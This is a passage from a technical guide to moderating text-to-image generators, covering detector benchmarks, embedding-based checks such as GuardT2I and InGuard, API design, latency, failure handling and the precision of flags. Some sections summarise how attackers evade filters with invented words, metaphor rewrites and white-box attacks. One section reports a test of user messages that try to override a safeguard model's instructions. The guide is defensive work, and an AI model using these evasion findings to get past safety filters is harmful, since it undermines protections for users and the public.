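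| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 17.7% |

(The paper prints 17.0% as the text classifier's average, but its 14 category figures average 24.7%. The printed figure matches the last category in that row, so it may be a copying error.)

The word list had a large advantage because it was built from the same prompts it was tested on. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick out keywords from the benchmark's prompts, then added the names of all the political figures, logos and cartoon characters that appeared in them. It is therefore unsurprising that the list matched 92.9% of the prompts. Jin and colleagues used a ready-made list on prompts that its makers had never seen, which is much closer to what an operator faces.

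The comparison also doesn't include false positive rates, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored a perfect 0%. A list long enough to cover 14 categories might well block many harmless requests.

The results by category are more useful than the averages. The image classifier for sexual content caught almost none of the images of violence, logos or politicians. Q16, which judges more broadly whether an image is inappropriate, caught much of the violence but missed most of the pornography. An operator that chose either one as its "unsafe image" filter could easily believe, mistakenly, that it covered both sexual content and violence.

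Zhang and colleagues then ran five attack methods against the same filters. The word list was weak against attacks that replace a forbidden word with an invented one. The text classifier caught the invented words fairly well, because it responds to more than exact spellings, but it was weak against prompts that a language model had rewritten as fluent metaphor. Jin and colleagues measured small classifiers' 98% recall on invented words, so an operator should also test them on fluent rewrites before relying on them.

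### Language models that follow a written policy

A policy-following model applies even the careless parts of its policy. The policy that Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o listed references to political figures, "famous individuals", famous characters and brand logos as unsafe. People routinely put such names in harmless image prompts. GPT-4o flagged 54.8% of the harmless prompts, plausibly because it applied those broad clauses more literally than GPT-4o-mini did. It also caught 88.2% of the copyright prompts, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

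Adding examples to the policy cut GPT-4o's false positive rate from 54.8% to 28.7%, while its recall fell only from 90.8% to 86.7%. For this family of detectors, rewriting the policy adjusts the balance between false positives and recall, much as moving a threshold does for a classifier. It is also much quicker than retraining when a new kind of abuse appears.

Using GPT-4o this way sends every prompt to OpenAI. An operator that wants to keep prompts on its own machines can run an open model instead. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two free models made for this job. The operator supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before labeling it.

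In OpenAI's hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The larger open model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, GPT-5 in its thinking mode 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. The strict scoring rule is part of why these figures look low. On an older OpenAI moderation set, both open models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. None of these tests used prompts written for an image generator.

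There are four practical limits:

- The models read only text, so they can't check an upload or a finished picture.
- OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. An operator that already has a large labelled set for one kind of harm may be better off training a classifier.
- The models are slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner looks at, and sometimes lets it finish its work after the user has received a reply.
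- The written reasoning can contain invented claims, including rules that aren't in the policy. A human reviewer shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why the model chose a label.

A policy-following model also has to read the attacker's text, which could contain instructions to the model. OpenAI tested two such models with user messages that tried to make them write a phrase their own instructions forbade. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the general-purpose models they were built from. The test used chat rather than classification, so the rate for a working detector could be quite different. A small classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't use them to change its rules, which is one good reason to keep one in front of the language model.

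### Detectors for the finished picture

Platforms face similar choices for the image check. Jin and colleagues tested seven detectors on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o did far better than the others, catching 86.4% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagging 2.9% of the harmless ones. The best of the small classifiers caught 54.7%, wrongly flagged 5.8%, and took about 0.2 seconds per picture. LlavaGuard, an open model that reads both images and text, caught 44.9% and took 12.6 seconds per picture, which is too slow for most products. Azure's image service caught 21.4% and almost never flagged a harmless picture.

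GPT-4o's false positive rate was 2.9% on pictures and 54.8% on prompts. The policy for pictures was nearly the same as the one for prompts, but it left out the copyright clause. That clause may have caused the gap, but the two test sets also differ in other ways.

OpenAI's moderation API caught 4.0% of the unsafe pictures in this test, with an AUC of 0.504, which is no better than guessing. Two later studies make that result hard to believe. One of them, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), found that OpenAI's API agreed with human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated images, compared with 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker. Agreement counts harmless pictures as well as unsafe ones, so it can't be converted into recall, but a detector that was guessing would be very unlikely to reach 89.2%.

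In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people rate 1,500 generated pictures for five kinds of harm. They then compared OpenAI's API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's open model ShieldGemma with those ratings, treating any score above 0.5 as a flag.

| Type of harm | OpenAI: recall | OpenAI: AUC | Rekognition: recall | Rekognition: AUC | ShieldGemma: recall | ShieldGemma: AUC |
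|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% | 0.92 | 70.7% | 0.83 | 20.1% | 0.50 |
| Violence and gore | 68.6% | 0.94 | 63.4% | 0.81 | 37.2% | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 0.95 | 64.9% | 0.71 | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 0.49 | 6.8% | 0.53 | 56.0% | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.47 | 0.0% | 0.49 | 31.7% | 0.46 |

OpenAI's API was the best of the three at ranking pictures for sexual content, self-harm and violence. Its recall on sexual content and self-harm was low because of the 0.5 threshold, but when it flagged a picture as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time. A lower threshold would fix much of the shortfall in recall. The labels may also account for part of it, since the researchers counted even "mild" content as unsafe.

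The scores from OpenAI's API carry almost no information about hate speech or stereotypes. Neither the API nor ShieldGemma has a specific category for either, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. People also find these subjects harder to judge. The eight raters agreed on them less often than on nudity or gore, and whether a flag at a rally is hateful can depend on what surrounds it. Misspelled text in an image can still convey a hateful message but get past a detector that reads text poorly.

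The gap between subjects could partly explain the 4.0% that Jin and colleagues found, because their unsafe pictures also included disinformation and illegal activity. But it can't easily explain an AUC of 0.504 on a set that included plenty of nudity and violence. A fault in how they called the API seems at least as likely. OpenAI's developer API also differs from the checks inside ChatGPT, which together would have caught 96.1% of violating images in the company's own test of instant mode.

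### Reading what the generator understood

The detectors described so far check either the prompt or the finished image. GuardT2I checks the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In many generators, a network called a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, and the rest of the generator works only from that. An attacker who replaces explicit words with nonsense still needs an embedding with roughly the same meaning as the explicit words, or the generator won't produce the forbidden image.

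Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, turn the embedding back into ordinary language and look at what comes out:

1. The generator's text encoder converts the prompt p into an embedding e, as it would anyway.
2. A language model with extra layers for reading embeddings translates e into a sentence, p′.
3. A word list checks p′ for 25 explicit terms. If it finds one, the system stops the image.
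4. A second small model measures how similar p′ is to p. If the similarity falls below a threshold s, the system also stops the image.
5. Otherwise generation continues.

The translation of a harmless prompt is almost the same as the original. In the paper's examples, harmless prompts scored between 0.90 and 1.00 for similarity, and adversarial ones between 0.01 and 0.37. The word list is much more useful on p′ than on p, because the explicit words the attacker removed from p tend to return in p′. Even so, the similarity test was better at separating adversarial prompts from harmless ones. On four sets of adversarial prompts, it had an average AUC of 0.95 on its own, compared with 0.60 for the word list alone.

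Training the translator took 10 million image captions and about 768 hours of graphics-card time. It needed no labels and no adversarial prompts, because the model only had to learn to recover a caption from its embedding. Some of the captions had to be explicit so that the model would learn the words it needs to reveal.

#### How well it works

Across six sets of adversarial prompts, GuardT2I had an average AUC of 0.968, compared with about 0.91 for OpenAI's moderation API and 0.77 for Azure's. Most of its lead over OpenAI's API came from the attack that inserts nonsense words, where GuardT2I scored 0.989 and OpenAI's API scored 0.730. OpenAI's API was slightly better on another set.

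GuardT2I does less well on false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of adversarial prompts, it wrongly flagged an average of 19.3% of normal ones. Yang, Gao and colleagues call the method harmless to normal prompts, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. The rate varied from 0.35% on one set of prompts to 41.7% on another. It was 35.0% on I2P, but that collection's unreliable labels may be partly responsible, since a detector can't flag 95% of it without flagging many harmless prompts.

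At a stricter setting, which allows 5% false alarms, 11.7% of attempts to get sexual images succeeded. The researchers also tested three methods that alter the generator to make such images harder to produce, and 62% to 72% of attempts succeeded against those.

The check took 0.059 seconds and can run while the generator is working, so it needn't add any wait. According to the paper, it responds about 300 times faster than the safety checker for finished images, but nearly all of that difference is the 17.8 seconds spent making the images. The safety checker itself took only 0.129 seconds.

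#### Attackers who know about it

Yang, Gao and colleagues also tested attackers with complete knowledge of GuardT2I and full access to both models. These attackers had two conflicting aims: the prompt had to produce a forbidden picture, and its translation had to stay close to what the attacker typed. The researchers used 100 prompts and varied the weight the attack gave to each aim.

When the attack put little weight on evading GuardT2I, 33% of the prompts got past it and 36% of those produced an unsafe image, for an overall success rate of 12%. With the most weight on evasion, 71% got past but only 12.7% of those produced an unsafe image, for an overall rate of 9%. The best balance had an overall success rate of 16%, and doubling the effort, to about 30 minutes of computing per prompt, raised it to 24%. An earlier study found that attacks beat the safety checker for finished images more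 than 85% of the time.

These numbers are encouraging but not very solid. The researchers judged whether images were unsafe with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which agreed with people only 59.0% of the time in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. The attack also works by searching for odd strings. A fluent metaphor might be harder to catch, because its translation could be as innocent as the original and pass both tests. GuardT2I let through a human-written prompt for a fake news image of Donald Trump. The researchers suggest adding his name to the word list, but that fix has the usual weakness of word lists.

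#### Who can use it

GuardT2I needs the prompt embedding from the generator's text encoder. An app that buys pictures through someone else's API can't use it, because the API returns only the picture. The app can't substitute its own text encoder, because different encoders produce different embeddings for the same prompt. For the same reason, the company running the generator would have to train a new translator whenever it changed encoders. Yang, Gao and colleagues tested GuardT2I only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

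GuardT2I is also harder to use in products where a chat model rewrites the prompt. The embedding then reflects the rewritten text, so comparing its translation with what the user typed would produce false alarms whenever the rewrite added detail. The operator would have to compare the translation with the rewritten prompt instead. But the rewrite has probably already removed any nonsense words, and much of GuardT2I's advantage comes from catching them.

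*InGuard* (2026), a newer method from a team at Alibaba, skips the translation. It averages the embeddings of all the words in the prompt and feeds the result to a small classifier, which grades the prompt for sexual content and gore and checks for five protected cartoon characters. InGuard blocks the worst prompts and leaves harmless ones alone. For those in between, it alters the embedding to try to get a safe picture instead of a refusal.

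A second detector then examines the picture partway through generation. The earlier section described methods of this kind built for older diffusion models. InGuard works on newer ones, which learn a direction v from the current noisy state x toward the finished picture. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, the detector can estimate the result early as

estimate = x + (1 − t) × v.

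The generator has already calculated v, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation, though classifying it takes some time. When this detector stopped an image, it saved 50% to 55.6% of the generation steps.

Alibaba's team tested InGuard on five recent open generators and reports that 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes were safe. That matched or beat a conventional pair of prompt and image checks, and InGuard disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than those checks did. The result shows that reading embeddings can work on current models, not just on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is weaker evidence about how InGuard handles attacks, because the test prompts were undisguised descriptions of real images written by an AI model, and the classifier had trained on other prompts made the same way.

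### A rule for choosing

The choice of detector depends first on how much of the generator a company can access. A company that runs its own generator should consider adding a detector that reads the embedding to its ordinary prompt check. The text encoder has already done most of the computation, so the extra check takes a fraction of a second. A company that only buys images through an API must choose a detector that reads text or finished images.

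How much an operator can use a language model depends on the time available. A small classifier takes around 20 milliseconds, so it can check every prompt before generation starts. A language model may need a second or more, but it can run while the image is being generated and still finish before the image is ready. The operator then pays to generate some images that are blocked before anyone sees them. If that costs too much, the classifier can check every prompt and pass only the ones it flags to the language model.

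Suppose NSFW-Text-Classifier screens every prompt and GPT-4o-mini reviews the ones it flags. Using the figures from Jin and colleagues, and assuming the two detectors' errors are independent, the pair would catch roughly 0.835 × 0.840, or 70%, of unsafe prompts and wrongly block 0.146 × 0.138, or 2.0%, of harmless ones. DistilBERT alone caught 63.5% with a false positive rate of 2.2%. In practice the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the pair's recall and false positive rate would both be higher than these estimates. GPT-4o-mini would process only about 15% of harmless prompts. It can't catch unsafe prompts that the first detector missed, so the first detector's threshold for flagging should be low.

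The type of harm decides the rest:

- **Nudity and gore:** a trained classifier or a moderation API is usually enough, provided that the operator sets its own threshold instead of accepting the default.
- **Hate speech, disinformation and other harms that depend on context:** use a language model with a carefully written policy, and expect more false alarms. The moderation services tested on pictures were close to guessing on stereotypes, and only ShieldGemma did noticeably better than that on hate speech.
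- **Protected characters and public figures:** a list of names is cheap and catches careless requests. A policy-following model can look for the rest, including descriptions that avoid the name.
- **Child sexual abuse material:** a general detector of sexual content can't replace hash matching and a purpose-built classifier, because it doesn't have to judge anyone's age.

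## Serving detection as a real-time API

A live service needs a detector's result before the picture reaches the user, and it needs a rule for acting on that result. Operators usually put their detectors behind a detection API. The product sends content to the API over the network, and the API returns scores or a decision.

### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI offers developers an API of this kind for free. It accepts text, images of up to 20 MB, or both. It returns an overall flag, a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, and a note of which inputs each score applies to. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". For example, a children's drawing app and a medical illustration service can use the same scores but block different pictures.

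An API can detect forbidden content by checking one item at a time, but this won't show that an account has sent nine similar requests in the past five minutes. To catch adversarial prompts too, the API needs more information, such as the account's recent requests. Its response should include enough detail for someone to reconstruct the decision months later.

| | Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
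| In | The user's prompt and the chat model's rewrite | Each can contain something the other lacks |
| In | Uploaded images | A harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can make a harmful request together |
| In | Recent conversation | A user may have spread the request over several messages |
| In | Pseudonymous account identifier | It links the request to earlier ones without a name |
| Out | Score for each category | The operator can set its own thresholds |
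| Out | Decision: allow, block, alter or hold | The product needs one instruction to follow |
| Out | Policy version and detector version | Both change over time |
| Out | Status of each check | A low score is different from a check that never ran |
| Out | Request ID | A user who appeals can point to the right decision |

OpenAI tells developers to create the account identifier by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which produces a random-looking string that is always the same for the same person. Developers can attach this string to image generation and editing requests. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so an app that uses one API for chat and another for images must send the same string to both.

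The status field keeps developers from mistaking an unchecked category for a clean result, which is easy to do with OpenAI's moderation API. Only six of that API's 13 categories work on images. If a developer sends an image without text, the other seven scores come back as 0, including those for hate and for sexual content involving minors, so an app may record the image as clean in categories that were never checked.

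Model versions matter because vendors change their detectors. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its API and warns that thresholds based on the scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) identifies the model by a dated name. An operator that stores the dated name with every score can tell whether a sudden rise in flags came from its users or from an upgrade.

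### The time budget for one request

Suppose a generator takes six seconds to make a picture, and the operator uses detectors about as fast as those in the previous section. The text classifier takes 0.02 seconds, the upload check 0.2, a language model's review of the whole request 1.4, and the final image check 0.5. A sensible order would be:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The text classifier and upload check start together |
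| 0.2 s | Both have passed the request, so generation starts. The language model starts its review at the same moment |
| 1.6 s | The language model returns a verdict. If it is "block", the operator cancels the generation |
| 6.2 s | The picture is ready and the final image check starts |
| 6.7 s | The user receives the picture |

The total wait is

max(text check, upload check) + max(generation, review) + image check = 0.2 + 6 + 0.5 = 6.7 seconds.

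Running every step one after another would take 8.1 seconds. Running the review during generation shortens the wait for allowed requests and is well worth the generator time it wastes, which is 1.4 seconds whenever the language model blocks a request. If the model blocks 2% of requests, the waste averages 0.028 seconds per request, or less than half a percent of the generator's work.

Only the quick checks have to finish before generation starts, but every check that can block a picture has to finish before delivery. In this example the language model has 4.6 seconds to spare, but a faster generator would remove that margin. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 0.65 seconds per picture for the open model Flux on a data-centre graphics card. With the same checks, the user would wait 2.1 seconds, more than three times the generation time. The operator would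 then have to find a faster reviewer, or use the slow one only for requests that already look suspicious.

### Waiting for the verdict or reviewing afterwards

When a product streams its output, the operator can check each chunk before or after the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for text from AI models on Amazon's cloud. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each chunk before the user receives it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately while the filter scans it in the background, so inappropriate text can appear before the filter blocks the rest.

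A still image usually arrives all at once, so the operator can't stop it partway through delivery. The operator should therefore wait for the verdict before delivering it, especially since half a second adds little to a six-second wait. A review after delivery can still lead to action against the account, and it can use methods too slow for the real-time check.

The operator can also delay responses only for users it suspects of breaking the rules. OpenAI may hold back a streamed response from such a user while it runs extra checks, then release the response if it passes. OpenAI describes this mainly as a safeguard against dangerous biology and chemistry requests to its text models, but it would suit image generators too. A user who is wrongly suspected waits a few seconds, which is far milder than a refusal.

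#### Runway's live video

Live video is the hardest case, because waiting would spoil the product. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that the video company Runway designed before releasing its real-time models:

1. Runway checks the prompt and any uploaded image or video. This has to be faster than the same check for ordinary video, because users expect the stream to start quickly.
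2. The stream starts. Runway sends frames from it to a detector while the user watches.
3. If the detector finds forbidden content, Runway halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check looks at it as a whole, since a frame that seems fine alone can be a problem in context.

The second step uses CoPE-B, a detection model from the company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than 0.5 seconds on average.

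McDowell calls this synchronous moderation because it runs during the stream. By Amazon's definitions it is asynchronous, because the user sees each frame before the verdict. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped most of the worst content. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and those that did sometimes briefly showed forbidden content, such as a woman's nipples, before the stream stopped.

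McDowell puts the exposure at less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another. Neither is a guaranteed maximum. The exposure is

time until the next sampled frame + review time + time to halt the stream,

and Runway gives a figure only for the middle term, as an average. At 24 frames per second, even half a second is 12 frames. The final check can withhold the file, but it can't erase a screen recording.

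Runway could remove most of these glimpses by showing the stream a second late, as broadcasters sometimes do with live television. But the user would then feel a second of lag after every instruction, which defeats much of the purpose of real-time video. Accepting a brief glimpse of adult nudity seems reasonable, but not of sexual images of a child or a real person, because a single captured frame can do lasting harm. For those, the operator has to rely on a strict input check and refuse doubtful uploads before the stream begins. Runway compares all uploads with databases of known CSAM and runs a classifier to detect new material.

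### When a detector is down

Every operator needs a rule for requests that its detectors fail to check. The operator can let these requests through ("fail open") or block them ("fail closed").

The content filter for models on Microsoft's Azure cloud fails open, according to documentation from late 2025. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response contains an error message in place of the filter's result. An app that doesn't check for this error will deliver the output as if it had passed. OpenAI also returns an error in place of scores when moderation of a text response fails, but it lets the app decide what to do next, and its sample code stops when it gets the error.

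Failing open, or letting requests through when the check fails, keeps the product running, and most of the unchecked pictures will be harmless. But people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a check that failed on one request in a thousand would leave 4 million images a week unchecked. A fail-open rule also gives attackers a reason to try to slow the detector down.

The rule can differ between checks. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, both checks together missed 27 of 685 violating pictures. The misses would have risen to 87 without the prompt check and to 156 without the image check. An operator with similar numbers could let requests through during a short outage of the prompt check, as long as the image check still works. It should withhold pictures when the image check is down, because no later check can catch a mistake. Uploads should also wait if the CSAM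 check is unavailable.

A retry will fix many brief faults, and a small backup classifier on the operator's own machines can cover longer ones. If the detector is a language model and the software can't read a verdict in its answer, the check should count as failed. Treating the answer as permission could let an adversarial prompt through because of a formatting error.

### One check or two, built or bought

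A single check for every request is easier to test, and everyone waits about the same time. CoPE-B shows that this can work when the model is fast enough. The usual alternative is to put a cheap detector first and send only what it flags to an expensive one. The average processing time per request is then

cheap check + share passed on × expensive check.

If a fast check takes 0.02 seconds and passes 15% of requests to a model that takes 1.4 seconds, detection takes an average of 0.23 seconds per request, about a sixth of the time needed to run the slower model on everything.

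OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for self-harm and biology, where small classifiers choose what the company's Safety Reasoner reviews. For image generation and Sora 2, the company describes "step-wise evaluations" that block unsafe outputs in real time, but doesn't explain what the steps are. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy use of the reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are.

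Whether to build or buy a detector depends mostly on the type of harm. An in-house detector can follow the operator's own rules and use account history, and the operator decides when it changes. A purchased detector is ready immediately, but it adds a network request and sends users' content to another company.

For CSAM, buying a classifier is nearly always better than building one, because an ordinary company can't lawfully collect the images needed to train it. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier developed with the child-safety organisation Thorn. Hive converts each image or video into a list of numbers, deletes the original, and classifies the numbers. It is merging this service with its hash matching, so one API call will check for both known and new material. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation API, and offers a separate classifier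 to approved organisations.

Operators can also combine the two approaches. Runway designed the system around the detector for its live video, including when to sample frames and when to stop, but didn't train the detector from scratch. This division of labour is probably right for most companies, because the model is hard to build and fairly easy to replace, while the rules about what to block and when depend on the product.

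### Who is responsible when nobody sees everything

Many image apps rent their generator from one company and their moderation from another. Each company then has only part of the evidence.

| | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| App | Its users' accounts, messages and uploads | The same person's activity in other apps |
| Model provider | Requests from many apps, and the finished pictures | Which person inside an app sent a request, unless the app attaches an identifier |
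| Moderation vendor | The items its customers send for scoring | What the user did before, and whether the customer blocked the item |

The providers place much of the responsibility on the app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that they must ensure their users comply with the law. Runway's *Content Moderation System* warns that Runway will suspend an API account if too many of its requests are blocked, and suggests that apps add their own moderation first. An app could therefore lose access to the generator because of a few abusive users.

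Identifiers reduce that risk by letting the provider block one user instead of the whole app. Vercel routes apps' requests to several model providers and, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, passes the identifier to whichever provider handles the request. However, OpenAI accepts identifiers of up to 128 characters for images, while Vercel's limit is 64 and one of its interfaces cuts off anything longer. An app that sends requests both directly to OpenAI and through Vercel could make one person look like two if the identifier is longer than 64 characters.

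Developers also can't assume that their provider filters anything. Bria's *Content Moderation* describes a filter for input and output images that is off unless the developer turns it on. Bria argues that its carefully selected training data already makes harmful pictures less likely. In 2025, Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, let API customers disable the safety checker and use their own. This is reasonable, since the checker produced false alarms. But an app that moves from a provider with a compulsory filter to one with an optional filter can lose protection even if its own detection code stays the same.

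The app should therefore make the final decision and check every picture before showing it, whatever its provider does. It has the most information about the user and is the last company able to hold the picture back. The provider should still keep a minimum set of checks that no customer can disable, at least for child abuse material, because a malicious app won't run its own checks. The vendor has a narrower duty to return accurate scores, give notice of changes, and make failures obvious. All three should agree in advance on who keeps evidence and who reports crimes. A vendor that deletes every original image before classifying it, as Hive does, won't have the evidence later.

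### What to tell the user

After a flag, the operator can explain the refusal, return a vague error, or change the request and produce a different picture.

Companies differ in how much they explain when they block a request or image. Google Cloud's image models can return a code for the category of harm. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, returns "Request Moderated" when it blocks an input and "Content Moderated" when it blocks a finished picture, without naming a category. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that their third picture request had failed with a generic safety message, a request ID and the address of the help centre. The user found no form there for reporting a mistake, and another user replied that they should use the support chat.

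A clear reason for a refusal helps an honest person fix the request or appeal. It also helps an attacker work out which check to avoid, so there is a case for naming the broad category but not the score or the phrase that triggered the flag. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* suggests rephrasing the prompt. Someone who follows this advice will send several similar versions of a blocked request, as an attacker would. An operator that invites people to rephrase shouldn't treat the first few retries as evidence against them.

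#### Refusing or softening

Changing the request lets the user get something, and gives an attacker less information about the filter. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which tends to soften pictures, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which relies more on blocking, offer a comparison. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report*, ran two attack methods against both products, and an AI model judged the pictures. These are the results for the stronger method, with 100 prompts in each category:

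| | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful | Nano Banana Pro: safe picture | Seedream 4.5: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful | Seedream 4.5: safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 73% | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 65% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Hate | 43% | 33% | 24% | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| Average | 18% | 28% | 54% | 42% | 38% | 20% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the gap in safe pictures, 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 20% for Seedream. But that measure doesn't count refusals as successes, even though they also keep harmful pictures from the user. The gap in harmful pictures is much smaller, 28% for Nano Banana Pro and 38% for Seedream, and it comes entirely from hate. On nudity and violence, Seedream, which often refused, let fewer harmful pictures through than Nano Banana Pro, which softened them.

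Seedream refused only 11% of the hate prompts, apparently because it failed to recognise them, so its weakness on hate doesn't show that refusing is a bad strategy. Nano Banana Pro did better partly by refusing far more often, and hate was the only category where it relied heavily on refusals. The results favour softening a request when a safe version exists and refusing it otherwise. Softening can still leave the harm in place, and some of Nano Banana Pro's milder pictures demeaned people through caricature.

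If the operator silently changes a prompt, honest users may not realise why the picture is wrong and may pay for several more attempts. The operator can avoid this by telling users that it changed the prompt. OpenAI already returns the rewritten prompt to developers, so an app could display it.

#### Changing the prompt without access to the model

An app that rents its generator can't retrain it to soften pictures, but it can change the prompt. DiSCO, the method from Zhang and colleagues, does this by adding words to the end. It starts only after an image check has flagged the first picture:

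1. A language model proposes possible next words for the prompt.
2. The generator makes a rough picture from each version.
3. DiSCO compares each picture with samples from 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures that the same generator made earlier. By default, the score is half the average similarity to the safe samples minus half the average similarity to the unsafe ones.
4. It keeps the four best versions and repeats the process until it has added 12 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The best version then goes to the generator for a full-quality picture.

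The search takes 180 trial pictures (4 + 11 × 16). Across four generators, four additional defences and four attack methods, it reduced the average share of prompts that produced nudity from 32.9% to 18.8%.

An app could have stopped all of those pictures more simply by withholding every picture the nudity detector flagged. That would have brought the measured rate to zero, because the same detector flagged the prompts to change and scored the results. DiSCO's advantage over withholding is that about 43% of the flagged prompts produced a picture the app could show instead of a refusal. The app would still have to check each new picture and block any that were still flagged.

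The search is also too slow for live use, taking between 72 and 140 seconds per flagged prompt, depending on the generator and hardware. On Flux, one search took about 190 times as long as generating one picture, so flagging 1% of requests would nearly triple an app's total generation time. The added words can also change the picture's subject, sometimes by introducing popular cartoon characters such as Minions.

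Much of the benefit may be available without the search. In a test on 340 prompts that had all produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding words without searching for the best ones left 73.2% of the results unsafe. The full search left 63.1%, so about 27 of the 37 percentage points of improvement required no search. An app with time for one more picture could change the prompt once, run the image check again, and tell the user about the change if the new picture passes. If it fails, the app should refuse the request.

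## Setting thresholds and handling false alarms

An operator's decision to refuse a request, soften it or suspend an account usually starts with a flag from a detector. On a large service most flags are probably wrong, even if the detector is rarely mistaken, because harmless images vastly outnumber forbidden ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. The share that breaks the company's rules isn't public, so this example assumes 1 in 10,000, or 400,000 images a week. It also assumes that a single check screens every image, with the 43.8% recall and 0.14% false positive rate that OpenAI's moderation API had in the comparison of twelve detectors.

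| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 175,200 | 224,800 | 400,000 |
| Permitted | 5,599,440 | 3,994,000,560 | 3,999,600,000 |
| Total | 5,774,640 | 3,994,225,360 | 4,000,000,000 |

Precision is 175,200 / 5,774,640, or 3%, so each correct flag comes with 32 false ones. Reviewing every flag for 30 seconds would take about 48,000 hours a week, which would require about 1,200 full-time reviewers working without breaks. They would still not see the 224,800 forbidden images that the check missed.

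For a prevalence π, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f).

The example shows the scale of the problem, but it isn't an estimate of OpenAI's real workload. ChatGPT uses different checks from the public API, and the benchmark measured prompts, while this calculation counts images. The 0.14% false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 14 of the benchmark's 10,000 harmless prompts, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.23%. That range would mean 3 million to 9 million false flags a week and a precision of 2% to 5%, so most flags would be wrong in either case.

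### Adding a second check

The effect of a second check is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any check, the odds that an image is forbidden are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the first check multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, here 0.438 / 0.0014 ≈ 313, which raises them to about 1 to 32. If a second check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines every flagged image, and the two checks make their errors independently, a second flag multiplies the odds by another 90, to about 2.8 to 1, or a precision of 74%.

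That leaves about 158,000 correct flags and 56,000 false ones, enough work for 45 reviewers instead of 1,200. The second check also wrongly clears 17,520 forbidden images that the first one caught, so the two checks together have a recall of 39.4%.

If the second check is a language model that handles one item at a time and takes 1.4 seconds per item, the operator would need about 13 copies running around the clock to review the flags, or about 9,300 to review every image.

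The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. The 1% false positive rate applies to ordinary harmless images, but the only harmless images that reach the second check are those the first one wrongly flagged. These might include marble nudes, surgical diagrams and Halloween costumes with fake blood, which are hard for any detector to classify. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of them, precision falls from 74% to 22%. If it wrongly flags 30%, precision falls to 9%.

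An operator can measure how often two detectors share false alarms by running the second on a sample of the first one's known false alarms. The overlap should be smaller when the detectors use different evidence, such as the prompt and the finished picture, than when they are similar classifiers run on the same text.

The assumed error rates are also generous. If the second check had GPT-4o's rates from the image tests, a recall of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 2.9%, precision would be 48% even with independent errors. OpenAI's open policy-following models could also serve as the second check, but they make a fair number of mistakes too. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations between people and chatbots, OpenAI reports F1 scores of 79.3% for the larger model and 79.9% for the smaller one, so the larger model's extra computation did not improve the score. A detector with an F1 score near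 80% might miss one toxic message in five and be wrong about one flag in five.

### How prevalence changes the result

The next table repeats the calculation for 4 billion images at other prevalence levels. The last column uses the original second check, with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate and independent errors.

| Prevalence | Correct flags, one check | False flags, one check | Precision, one check | Precision, two checks |
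|---|---|---|---|---|
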